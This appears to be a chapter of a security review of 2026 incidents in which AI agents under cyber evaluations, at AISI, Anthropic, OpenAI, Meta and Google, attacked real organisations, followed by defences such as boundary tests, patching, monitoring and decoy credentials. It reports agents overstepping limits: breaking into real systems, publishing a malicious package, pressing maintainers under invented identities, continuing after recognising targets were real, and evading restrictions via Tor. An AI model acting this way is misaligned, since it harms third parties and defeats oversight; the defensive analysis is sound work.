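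Better protection of the flags might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's account emphasises the search for solutions. The agents already had the flags and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. An evaluator who hides the answers therefore also has to remove the impossible tasks that led agents to attack the scoring.

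## Tests with open internet access and misconfigured boundaries

An agent can reach outside systems without exploiting a software flaw if its test environment has internet access. In 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in one security evaluation, and the outside evaluator Irregular mistakenly left a connection open in tests that its customers believed to be offline. In both cases, agents acted against real people or organisations.

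### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for security tests, with an older one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as breaking into three connected simulated environments to retrieve a flag. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

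AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of scope. This figure is at best a rough guide, because a single agent took most of the out-of-scope actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

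In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of the task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026). The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainers to accept the code. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server in its test environment to the internet, though the server never worked as intended.

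AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it ran it only in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

No agent escaped its sandbox, and AISI says that none tried to. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. Given that, and with the classifiers also turned off, he was not surprised that they attacked real targets.

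### AISI's explanation

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the task they had been set, and several conditions led them to go out of scope. One was a task design error, a misconfigured prompt that in a number of runs made the agent conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. This error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

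The instructions were also incomplete. The prompt listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems they could not. However, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed such instructions.

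AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation, so its general security monitoring detected the problem only after the agents had acted.

These explanations come from a review of what happened rather than an experiment that changed one condition at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. AISI also cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

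### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar attacks. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, all in environments that Irregular had built. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.

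In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a fictional company whose name matched a real domain. It found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

Mythos 5 caused the second incident. The fictional company's documents told employees to install a software package that did not exist, and nobody had reserved its name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

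The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed a third party's systems. The first review had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and found the same four incidents. The same partner had built all four evaluations, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). At least some of the partner's tests had therefore been open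 to the internet about six months before anyone noticed.

### Irregular's other customers

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test. One had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta announced a similar case in early August. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that Meta had also learned of its case from Irregular.

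Google's case was the last to become public. *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Google confirmed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May. The model guessed passwords at one company and found credentials in public code for the other two. Google said the model had stopped each time, and gave this as a reason for not disclosing the incidents. Tech Trenches attributes this case, like the others, to Irregular's environments.

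| Tests | What was meant to be closed | What was open | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks outside the range, with no technical block | The internet, on purpose | AISI's security monitoring |
| Anthropic, four incidents | All internet access | The internet, by mistake | Anthropic, in reviews of old transcripts |
| OpenAI | All internet access | The internet, by mistake | Irregular |
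| Meta | All internet access | The internet, by mistake | Irregular |
| Google | Presumably all internet access | The internet | Unclear; a newspaper's inquiry preceded Google's confirmation |

At least two of the organisations that Claude attacked had not detected the attack before Anthropic contacted them, so evaluators cannot count on victims to alert them to an open boundary.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the evaluation in which a fictional company shared its name with a real domain. The evaluation tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from the company's database. The engineers had checked that the name was not in use but missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the company's name and internal addresses. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it went to the real domain. One model also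 went to a site with a similar name and found credentials there.

Irregular says its customers' disclosures all stem from one issue in a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. Irregular has not published a total, and *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether other customers were affected. Irregular promised a white paper on running such evaluations securely but set no date, and the paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

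CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports a similar case outside Irregular, in which the model Kimi K3 used a sandbox misconfiguration to reach external resources.

### Whether the models should have stopped

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. The models had instructions to attack a target and had been told, falsely, that everything they could reach was simulated. thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, argues the opposite, saying that Claude should have realised it was acting in the real world and alerted Anthropic.

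The transcripts contain evidence for both sides. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. It did not recognise that the certificates of the sites it contacted were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The false assurance in the prompt made this mistake easier to make, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real.

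Anthropic's research model stopped only after it had broken into a company. This timing matters for sandbox design because even a model that behaves well once it understands its situation can do damage before then.

### Testing the boundary before the run

Unintended internet access is easy to find by checking for it. Before a run starts, a short program inside the sandbox can try to contact outside addresses, look up outside names and reach the internet through each permitted service. If any attempt succeeds, the harness cancels the run. The program has to run in a sandbox with the same settings as the agent's, since an engineer's machine may be configured differently. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

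A connection test is a much better way to find an open route than reading transcripts afterwards. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. An evaluator who read 100 transcripts at random would have had at most about a 1% chance of seeing an incident. A connection test could have revealed the open route in the first affected run, because the route was open whether or not the agent used it.

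The same program should check that the intended target is reachable. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model looked elsewhere only after it had difficulty reaching its fictional target.

Evaluators should repeat boundary tests at intervals during a long run, because someone can change a firewall partway through. These tests also cover only the routes their author thought of. Thezvi faults the developers for not first having the models try their best to break out. This could reveal less obvious routes, but it is risky. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that October 2026 guidance from three US agencies recommends using AI systems for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The guidance also recommends that operators confirm their outbound allowlists work before restarting agents after an incident.

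### Names and addresses that belong to nobody else

The bodies that manage internet names and addresses reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test" and ".example", that nobody can register, and blocks of addresses for private networks that the public internet does not carry traffic to. If a fictional company uses only these names and addresses, an agent that follows them cannot reach a real company, even if the internet connection is open by mistake.

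The disadvantage is that the agent can tell from a name ending in ".test" that it is in a test. An evaluator who wants a realistic name can register the domain and keep it for as long as the evaluation is in use. Evaluators can do the same for any package or account name in the fictional documents. Registering the name would have removed the opening that Mythos 5 used on PyPI.

Because new domains appear constantly, Irregular plans to check its fictional names again before each run. Woodward pointed out that this helps only if the domain became relevant after the test was designed, and Irregular has not said whether that happened here. Searching domain registrations directly before the first run would also catch older matches, even for obscure sites. Neither method stops an agent from visiting a site with a similar name, so safe names can only supplement a closed network.

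### A simulated internet

Some tests require the agent to believe it has internet access, or at least to use services like those on the internet. An evaluator can build these services inside a closed network. An internal name server answers each lookup with an address on that network, and machines at those addresses imitate websites, a package registry, a mail service and a code-hosting site. An internal authority issues certificates that the sandbox is configured to trust, so encrypted connections work normally. Requests for anything the evaluator has not built return an error, and the evaluator can use the log of these errors to decide what to add next.

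In AISI's case, such a network could have included an imitation of GitHub, with project maintainers played by scripts or another model. The evaluators could then have watched an agent try to deceive a maintainer without exposing a real person to the attempt.

A simulated internet will always lack most of what the real one contains, and an agent may notice the gaps. Even open access does not guarantee a realistic test of how an agent would treat real people, because the agent may believe that the real network is simulated. Mythos 5 made this mistake, which suggests that the problem has no complete solution.

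### Written scope and solvable tasks

A written scope specifies which systems the agent may attack and how it may use everything else it can reach. Anthropic's prompts specified neither and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The company thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

The scope given in the prompt also has to be accurate. A prompt that wrongly says "you have no internet access" removes the agent's reason to be careful. Telling the agent that any system not on the list is real and off limits is safer, because that instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. But the instruction does not replace a technical block. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that published changes without being asked, and did so again after the author wrote a rule against it without removing the agent's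 permission to publish.

The evaluator can check that a task is solvable by running a known solution from start to finish in the same environment and with the same prompt that the agent will receive. This would catch an unreachable target or a missing file. A person also has to read the instructions, because a prompt that wrongly implies there is no solution can pass this test. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. These checks should reduce the pressure on agents to look for other routes, though AISI's own runs show that some will do so anyway.

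### Dividing the work between developer and evaluator

In Anthropic's tests, one company wrote a prompt saying there was no internet access, while another ran the machines, which were connected to the internet. Either company could have discovered the contradiction, but their arrangements did not require either to check for it. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each test's setup and assumptions. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers, and how it assesses requests for internet access.

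One workable division of duties would be for the evaluator, which controls the network, to list every open destination and run a connection test. The developer, which knows how capable the new model is, would decide whether those destinations are acceptable and run its own connection test. If each company missed an open route one time in ten and the two tests were independent, both would miss it one time in a hundred. If the developer only read the evaluator's result, they would still miss it one time in ten.

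Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, so any check that needs a person for each run will probably be skipped. Automated checks take seconds, which leaves people free to concentrate on decisions that a program cannot make, such as whether a test needs internet access.

Both sides also need a record of each run's configuration. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers an error three months later could tell a customer which of its runs were affected. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which suggests that such records were incomplete or hard to search. Participants at a May workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's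 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms should also specify who informs outside victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a security company executive, notes that Google took roughly four months to confirm the May breaches.

### How much realism requires the real internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model can do. This is a serious objection to cutting every test off from the internet, because a developer that underestimates a model may release it with safeguards that are too weak, which could do much more harm than a failed evaluation.

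Static package stores and cached pages can still replace most of what an attacker gets from the internet, including the tools that AISI's agents were meant to download. They leave out contact with live services and real people, which caused the harm in these incidents. The people and companies contacted had not agreed to take part in the tests.

AISI has drawn a similar conclusion and is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in its other evaluations. It will also require a justification each time a test is given internet access. If a test depends on a live service, an evaluator can ask the service's owner for permission and allow traffic only to that service. If the agent tries to message a stranger or publish code, a person can approve each request before it leaves the network. Waiting for approval slows the agent down and makes the test less like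 a real attack, but the evaluator can still record what the agent tried to do.

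## Patching and the time a flaw stays open

An evaluator can correct a wrong setting as soon as someone notices it, but a flaw in the software itself usually stays open until the vendor writes a fix and the evaluator installs it. This period is called patch latency, and an agent that can reach the software can exploit the flaw at any point during it.

Faster patching helps only with flaws that someone has reported. In July 2026, it might have kept OpenAI's agents from taking over a host machine, but it could not have closed the route they used to reach the internet.

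### Who controls each stage

Patch latency normally has three stages: the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, the vendor produces a fix, and the operator installs it. An evaluator has to add a first stage, noticing the flaw, because the agent under test may be the one that finds it and staff may not realise for days. The table shows all four stages for the flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI's package proxy, that let agents turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's.

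| Stage | Who controls it | What shortens it | The credential flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First misuse to discovery by staff | Operator | Monitoring; searching one's own systems for flaws | 26 June to 5 July: 9 days |
| Discovery to report | Operator | A contact at the vendor; an example that reproduces the flaw | 5 to 6 July: 1 day |
| Report to fix | Vendor | Help with reproducing the flaw and testing the fix | 6 to 15 July: 9 days |
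| Fix to installation | Operator | Software inventories, automatic rebuilds, live patching | No published date |

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, which lists versions and their fixes. JFrog's description of its 15 July fix closely matches the flaw OpenAI describes.

OpenAI could have shortened the exposure most by finding the flaw sooner. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the proxy, but they did not find the flaw until the following week. If they had found and reported it on 27 June and JFrog had still taken nine days to fix it, the fix would have appeared around 6 July.

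The vendor's stage is harder for an operator to influence. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws in its installation and check the patches. An organisation that uses open-source software can also write its own patch, but it has to maintain it until the official one appears.

### Zero-days and known unpatched flaws

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory that JFrog did not know about, so OpenAI had no fix to install. On 19 July, agents took over the host beneath one of the proxy's containers through a kernel flaw that was already public. They obtained existing attack code and adapted it to the machine.

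OpenAI calls the kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, "recent" but gives no publication date, so it is unclear how long the host had been exposed. Still, this was the weakness that better patching could most plausibly have closed, because OpenAI could have checked its machines against public lists of flaws, which do not include zero-days.

Even an operator who installs every patch the day it comes out depends on other layers of protection, because only those layers can limit the damage from a zero-day until someone finds it.

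### The Artifactory flaws by date

OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and brought a rebuilt Artifactory service online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours later. OpenAI had blocked the functions that contained the credential flaw and removed the credential that many workloads shared. At 12:56 that afternoon, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed.

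At 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations only on 7 July, so agents in those tests took about a day at most to do this.

Agents also exploited other flaws for which JFrog had not yet released a fix. The next table compares the three cases with the clearest dates. OpenAI names the CVE for the image-cache flaw, while the other two flaws are matched to CVEs using JFrog's descriptions.

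| Flaw in Artifactory | First known misuse | OpenAI's mitigation | JFrog's fix | Misuse to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential renewal (CVE-2026-65616) | 26 June | 6 July | 15 July | 19 days |
| Image cache (CVE-2026-66384) | 9 July | 20 July | 12 August | 34 days |
| Handling of Ruby packages (CVE-2026-65617) | 13 July | 20 July | 27 July | 14 days |

On average, mitigation came about 9 days after the first misuse, and the public fix came about 22 days after the first misuse. Three flaws are too few to give a typical figure, but in each case OpenAI could protect itself at least a week before JFrog released a fix. For the image cache, OpenAI did this by cutting research workloads off from Artifactory altogether.

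JFrog released the fix for the credential flaw on 15 July, 9 days after OpenAI's report and 19 days after the first misuse. It published the CVE on 27 July, and counting to that date makes the response look slower, at 21 and 31 days. The releases of 27 July fixed other flaws, with nine CVEs in the two newer product lines and seven in the older 7.133 line.

Customers on the 7.133 line also had to move to a newer product line to get the fix, because JFrog gives 7.146.27 as the first version without the credential flaw. Such a move usually takes more testing than a small update.

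### JFrog's claim of less than two days

In a 5 August update to *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog claims that OpenAI had a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event". It does not identify the event, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the public dates.

OpenAI opened its incident on 5 July. Two days later, at 19:50 on 7 July, JFrog had still not released a public fix for the credential flaw. Agents reached the internet just over four hours later. The rebuilt service was running within two days of the incident being opened, but OpenAI had protected it by blocking functions.

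Suppose instead that the event is the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to discover the wider attack. OpenAI had blocked research access to Artifactory by 21 July, but JFrog did not release the fix for Ruby packages until 27 July or the one for the image cache until 12 August. OpenAI was helping to check the patches, so it may have received early versions. "Fully patched" could then mean that OpenAI had installed every fix that existed at the time.

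Counting from either starting point leaves out the time before staff noticed the attack. Two days from the first misuse on 26 June would have ended on 28 June, a week before anyone reported the flaw to JFrog. A vendor can reasonably start counting when it receives a report, but an evaluator needs to know how long agents could exploit the flaw.

JFrog calls remediation speed the leading factor in security and warns against vendors that leave a report unanswered for weeks. It patched the credential flaw in nine days, which compares well with that standard. But OpenAI had already blocked this flaw when agents found another way out, so an even faster patch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

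### Fixes that arrive before their announcement

A CVE can appear months after the fix. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), JFrog published on 27 July this high-severity flaw in how Artifactory checks access tokens. Versions 7.133.11 and later do not have the flaw, and JFrog released version 7.133.12 on 2 March. Customers could therefore have removed the flaw by upgrading at least 147 days before JFrog published it.

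Another flaw, CVE-2026-42018, could let someone who had not logged in obtain an internal token. JFrog fixed it in the 7.146 line on 28 April but in the 7.133 line only on 12 August, the day it published the CVE. During the 106 days between the fixes, an attacker might have found the flaw by comparing the 7.146 software before and after the fix, then tried to exploit it against customers still using the 7.133 line.

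NCSC-NL, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, published a warning on 31 July that lists CVE-2026-42016 with other Artifactory flaws. In it, NCSC-NL cites OpenAI as saying that a model had misused the listed flaws as zero-days. That description is too broad, because JFrog had fixed some of them months before. JFrog's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the official record of another listed flaw, includes a US government assessment from the day of publication that reports no exploitation.

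Since September, JFrog has required customers to log in to get new versions and has published fewer details. In its public notes for 26 October, it mentions several high-severity flaws but withholds their CVEs until a review is complete. This gives attackers less to work from, but operators who rely on CVEs to decide when to update cannot judge how urgent the update is. For software that agents can reach, it is safer to install every security release, whether or not it comes with a CVE.

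### How soon attackers follow

On 28 August, JFrog published CVE-2026-82329, a critical flaw that could give administrator rights to anyone able to reach an Artifactory server with default settings, and released a fix the same day. On 1 September, the Canadian government's Cyber Centre cited public reports in its *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September, and added two older Artifactory flaws on 11 September.

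| Flaw | Fix available | CVE published | Exploitation reported by | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-82329 | 28 August | 28 August | 1 September | 4 |
| CVE-2026-42018 | 28 April or 12 August, depending on the product line | 12 August | 11 September | 30 |
| CVE-2026-42016 | By 2 March | 27 July | 11 September | 46 |

The last two intervals are upper limits, because attacks may have begun well before CISA listed the flaws. The table covers only one product and only flaws that attackers exploited, so it cannot give an average for software in general.

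Four days is still short enough that a weekly update can come too late. If a fix is equally likely to appear at any point in the weekly cycle, 3 out of 7 fixes will wait more than four days to be installed. With a 30-day cycle, 26 out of 30 will. A daily update would always have been in time for CVE-2026-82329, provided that the attacks did not start before they were first reported.

Official deadlines have also been short in the most urgent cases. US federal civilian agencies had three days from CISA's listing to deal with CVE-2026-82329. That deadline fell on 5 September, eight days after publication and four days after the first government warning of exploitation. A 2019 CISA directive allowed 15 days for critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones.

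Evaluators should be stricter with software that an agent can reach, because the agent often holds a valid credential for it. A flaw that takes only an ordinary user account to exploit is therefore exposed to every agent that can install packages.

Severity ratings can also understate the danger of a flaw, so deadlines based on them may be too long. None of the nine flaws that JFrog fixed on 27 July had a critical rating, but JFrog warned that attackers could combine several flaws into a critical attack if an operator allowed access without a login. The image-cache flaw that agents misused from 9 July has only a medium rating. An evaluator can avoid this problem by basing the deadline on whether an agent can reach the component.

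### How many known flaws are open at once

The average number of open flaws follows from a simple formula, which queueing theory calls Little's law:

open known flaws = arrival rate × mean latency

Suppose vendors publish 24 serious flaws a year in the software an environment depends on. If the operator takes an average of 15 days to install a fix, the average number of flaws open at any time is 24 × 15/365, or about 1. If the operator takes 2 days, it is about 0.13. If the flaws arrive at random, at least one is open 63% of the time with the 15-day delay and 12% of the time with the 2-day delay.

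Artifactory alone exceeded that rate in the summer of 2026. Between 15 July and 28 August, JFrog listed fixes for 13 high-severity or critical flaws in the 7.146 line. At that pace, an operator with a latency of 15 days would have about four flaws open at a time, and one with a latency of 2 days would average about 0.6. The burst followed the discoveries at OpenAI and may not last, but better models could cause similar bursts in other products.

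The mean can also hide a forgotten machine. Suppose an operator takes 2 days to install each of 23 of the year's 24 fixes but leaves one server without the remaining fix for 300 days. The mean latency is then 14.4 days, almost the same as if every fix had taken two weeks. Finding that one server would do more good than speeding up the other 23 installations.

The formula leaves out zero-days, because nobody knows how many there are. A low result means an operator patches quickly, but an agent might still find a way out.

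### Emergency mitigation

A narrow mitigation blocks one function and leaves the rest of the service running. OpenAI's changes of 5 and 6 July were mostly of this kind. They closed the known flaw, but agents could still send requests to a large program with its own internet connection.

A broad mitigation removes the whole route, as OpenAI did on 20 July when it cut its research sandboxes off from Artifactory and the outside network. This protected against flaws that nobody had identified yet, but it also stopped work that needed packages. When agents have already compromised a service, a broad mitigation is the better first step, because investigators rarely know within hours how many flaws the agents have found.

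Vendors sometimes supply a mitigation themselves. JFrog described a workaround for customers who could not upgrade quickly after 28 August, which was to add a secret key to the settings and restart one service. It still recommended upgrading as the best remedy.

Switching off unneeded functions in advance can prevent an emergency. Between 26 June and 4 July, OpenAI's agents installed plugins in Artifactory that let them run their own commands. JFrog disabled the remote installation of plugins by default on 5 September. An evaluator that had no use for plugins could have blocked remote installation from the start, without waiting for the vendor or knowing of any flaw.

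### Installing fixes faster

A software inventory lists every component and the version actually running. On 2 November, JFrog updated Artifactory because of four CVEs in components from other developers. Such components may also be in an evaluator's harness or monitoring tools, and an inventory shows where. The inventory has to include supporting services as well as sandboxes, because the host that agents took over on 19 July was running the package proxy.

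Scheduled automatic rebuilds replace machines with new ones that contain the latest fixes. They suit evaluations because most sandboxes exist for only a few hours. With daily rebuilds, a machine that starts just before a fix arrives keeps the flaw until its run ends. GPT-6 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy test took 42.6 hours, so a flaw could stay open on some machines for two or three days unless the operator ended those runs early.

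Evaluators also need to decide what not to update. Two models can be compared fairly only if they receive the same tools, and a security exercise may contain flawed software on purpose. The software inside the sandbox can usually stay unpatched because isolation does not depend on it, but the host's kernel, the virtual machine monitor, the harness and the package proxy need to be kept up to date.

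The rebuild system must not fetch its software from a store that agents can alter. According to OpenAI, a newly created or restarted target container could have automatically run the altered file that agents placed in the package proxy in July. A rebuild meant to remove flaws could have spread an agent's code if it used software from the same store.

Kernel fixes normally require a restart. Live patching avoids this by replacing the faulty functions while the kernel runs, which lets long evaluations continue. It works well for small repairs, but some fixes change too much of the kernel to apply this way. The operator then has to move or end the runs on that host, or wait for them to finish and leave the flaw open longer.

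JFrog patches its cloud service directly, and it points out that customers who run the software themselves must put more effort into monitoring and updating it. Few evaluators of dangerous capabilities can use the cloud service, because it would give the sandbox network a permanent connection to the outside.

### Bad patches and staged roll-out

A patch can break things that worked before. After the 27 July update, some legitimate downloads could fail until an administrator approved their addresses. More seriously, versions of the 7.133 line after 7.133.12 could disconnect the service that synchronises package stores across sites. Operators who kept that line patched therefore risked losing the service, and JFrog's permanent solution was for them to move to the 7.146 line.

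A patch that breaks the package proxy can lower an agent's score or lead the agent to look for another way to get its tools.

In a staged roll-out, the operator installs a patch on one copy of a service, runs a fixed set of tasks against it and then updates the rest. This catches most obvious faults but leaves the other copies exposed for longer. With 24 serious flaws a year, a two-day trial for each patch adds 0.13 to the average number of open flaws, which doubles the average for an operator who otherwise takes two days to install a patch. For a component that agents can reach, a trial of an hour or two with automated tasks is a better compromise.

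The operator should also decide beforehand what to do if the patch fails. Returning to the old version restores the service but reopens the flaw, and by then the flaw may be public. It is safer to keep the affected tests switched off until a working patch is available.

### Pausing tests until a fix is in

Evaluators can usually stop the work that creates the risk, which a hospital or a bank often cannot do. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, eight days before JFrog released the fix for the credential flaw. The escape of 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face both happened within those eight days.

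Waiting for that one fix would have delayed these events but might not have prevented them. The agents escaped through a different flaw, which the service could still have had after the 15 July patch. A pause would have helped more if OpenAI had used the time to look for other flaws or to restrict the proxy's own internet connection.

It is therefore sensible to resume an evaluation only once the agent can no longer reach anything valuable through the affected component, even if that component has another flaw. Installing a patch does not ensure this by itself, but replacing the component with one that has no internet connection might, even before a patch exists.

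Pausing tests can delay a model's release or leave its abilities unmeasured. An evaluator can limit this disruption by pausing only the tests whose agents can reach the flawed component. A programming exercise in an offline sandbox, for example, could have continued throughout July if it had no connection to the package proxy.

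## Detecting an escape and stopping the test

Being able to pause a test is useful only once someone notices that an agent has gone out of bounds. The damage the agent can do depends on how long staff take to detect the activity, understand it well enough to act, and stop it. Different measures shorten each of these times, so it helps to consider them separately.

### What an agent cannot hide from outside

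An agent that controls its sandbox can change anything recorded there, including logs and the list of running programs. It has much less influence over records kept by machines outside the sandbox, so the most useful monitoring happens there.

Network flow records list which system contacted which other system, when, and how much data they exchanged, so they are useful even when the traffic is encrypted. OpenAI's first alert, on 27 June 2026, came from a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which ones respond. AISI's alert on 28 July came from data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Flow records are much less useful for detecting misuse of a permitted destination. AISI had allowed its agents to use GitHub, and in a flow record a malicious contribution there looks much like an ordinary one. AISI reports that the agent used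 Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, so without those restrictions AISI might have noticed even later.

Identity records show who created an account, gained a permission or requested a credential. On the evening of 26 June, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over the package proxy and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. No evaluation task required a new administrator, so an alarm on every new administrator account could have alerted staff that night. Responders did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July.

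Host sensors are programs on the host that watch for unexpected processes and for programs gaining extra privileges. They can see the processes in an ordinary container but not those inside a microVM, so stronger isolation leaves them less to observe. The operator can still watch the program that runs the microVM. Firecracker limits that program to a short list of system calls, so an attempt to make any other is a strong sign of trouble.

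Supporting services need their own checks. New plugins, new repositories and changed settings should be rare in a package proxy during a test, so the operator can regularly compare its configuration with an approved copy. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found all three in the company's proxy. An agent that controls a service can also alter its logs, so the service should send each entry to a separate system immediately.

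Monitoring tools can become targets too. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring. If a sensor stops reporting, an operator should therefore treat that as an alarm. OpenAI is adding automated probers, programs that regularly test whether its controls work. A prober can also test an alarm by attempting something forbidden while the operator measures how long the alert takes to arrive.

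### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake password or key that no legitimate task uses. An attempt to log in with one is strong evidence of a problem, even in a security test where scans and attacks are normal. The decoy has to be outside the systems the agent is supposed to attack, for example in the storage of a supporting service, because using a credential found inside the target network would be part of the exercise.

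*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. The software that runs the agent's tools stores the real credentials separately, and the text the model reads contains only decoys. Legitimate tools therefore keep working, while a filter checks the model's output for decoys. An agent could disguise a decoy by encoding it or spreading it over several messages, so the design also estimates how much has leaked over the whole conversation. An alarm on login attempts avoids this problem, because a disguised credential must be restored before anyone can use it.

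Decoys work best against an agent that collects everything it finds. On 19 July, agents listed and read 956 secrets in a storage service at OpenAI. Adding one decoy, with an alarm on every attempt to read it, would have caught an agent that read them all, but a selective agent might miss it. If the operator adds ten decoys to the 956 real secrets, an agent that reads 100 at random has about a two-in-three chance of opening at least one. The chance is lower if the agent can recognise decoys, so they need names and formats like those of the real secrets. The operator also has to exempt backup software and other programs that read the whole store from the alarm.

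OpenAI plans to add decoys of some kind, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", but has not described them.

### How long OpenAI and AISI took

The table separates OpenAI's missed warning in June from the alert that led to the shutdown in July. Times are in UTC.

| | OpenAI, June | OpenAI, July | AISI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of activity | 26 June: administrator rights over the proxy | 8 July: internet access | 25 July |
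| Alert | 27 June | 19 July, 12:03 | Morning of 28 July |
| Time to detect | About a day | 11.5 days | About 3 days |
| Time to understand | 8 days, until responders found the compromised proxy | About a day, until the link to Hugging Face | Minutes, until the evaluation team began reviewing the run and soon found the malicious code |
| Time from alert to stop | 8 days, until OpenAI took the proxy offline | 5 hours 34 minutes, until the first runs began to stop | Less than an hour |

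AISI stopped its runs quickly once it had an alert. Its security staff passed the alert to the evaluation team, which soon found the agent's malicious contribution on a public website. AISI then ended all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. But the agents had been active for about three days, so an even faster shutdown would have made little difference. A member of the public had identified the malicious code while the agent was still working, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces.

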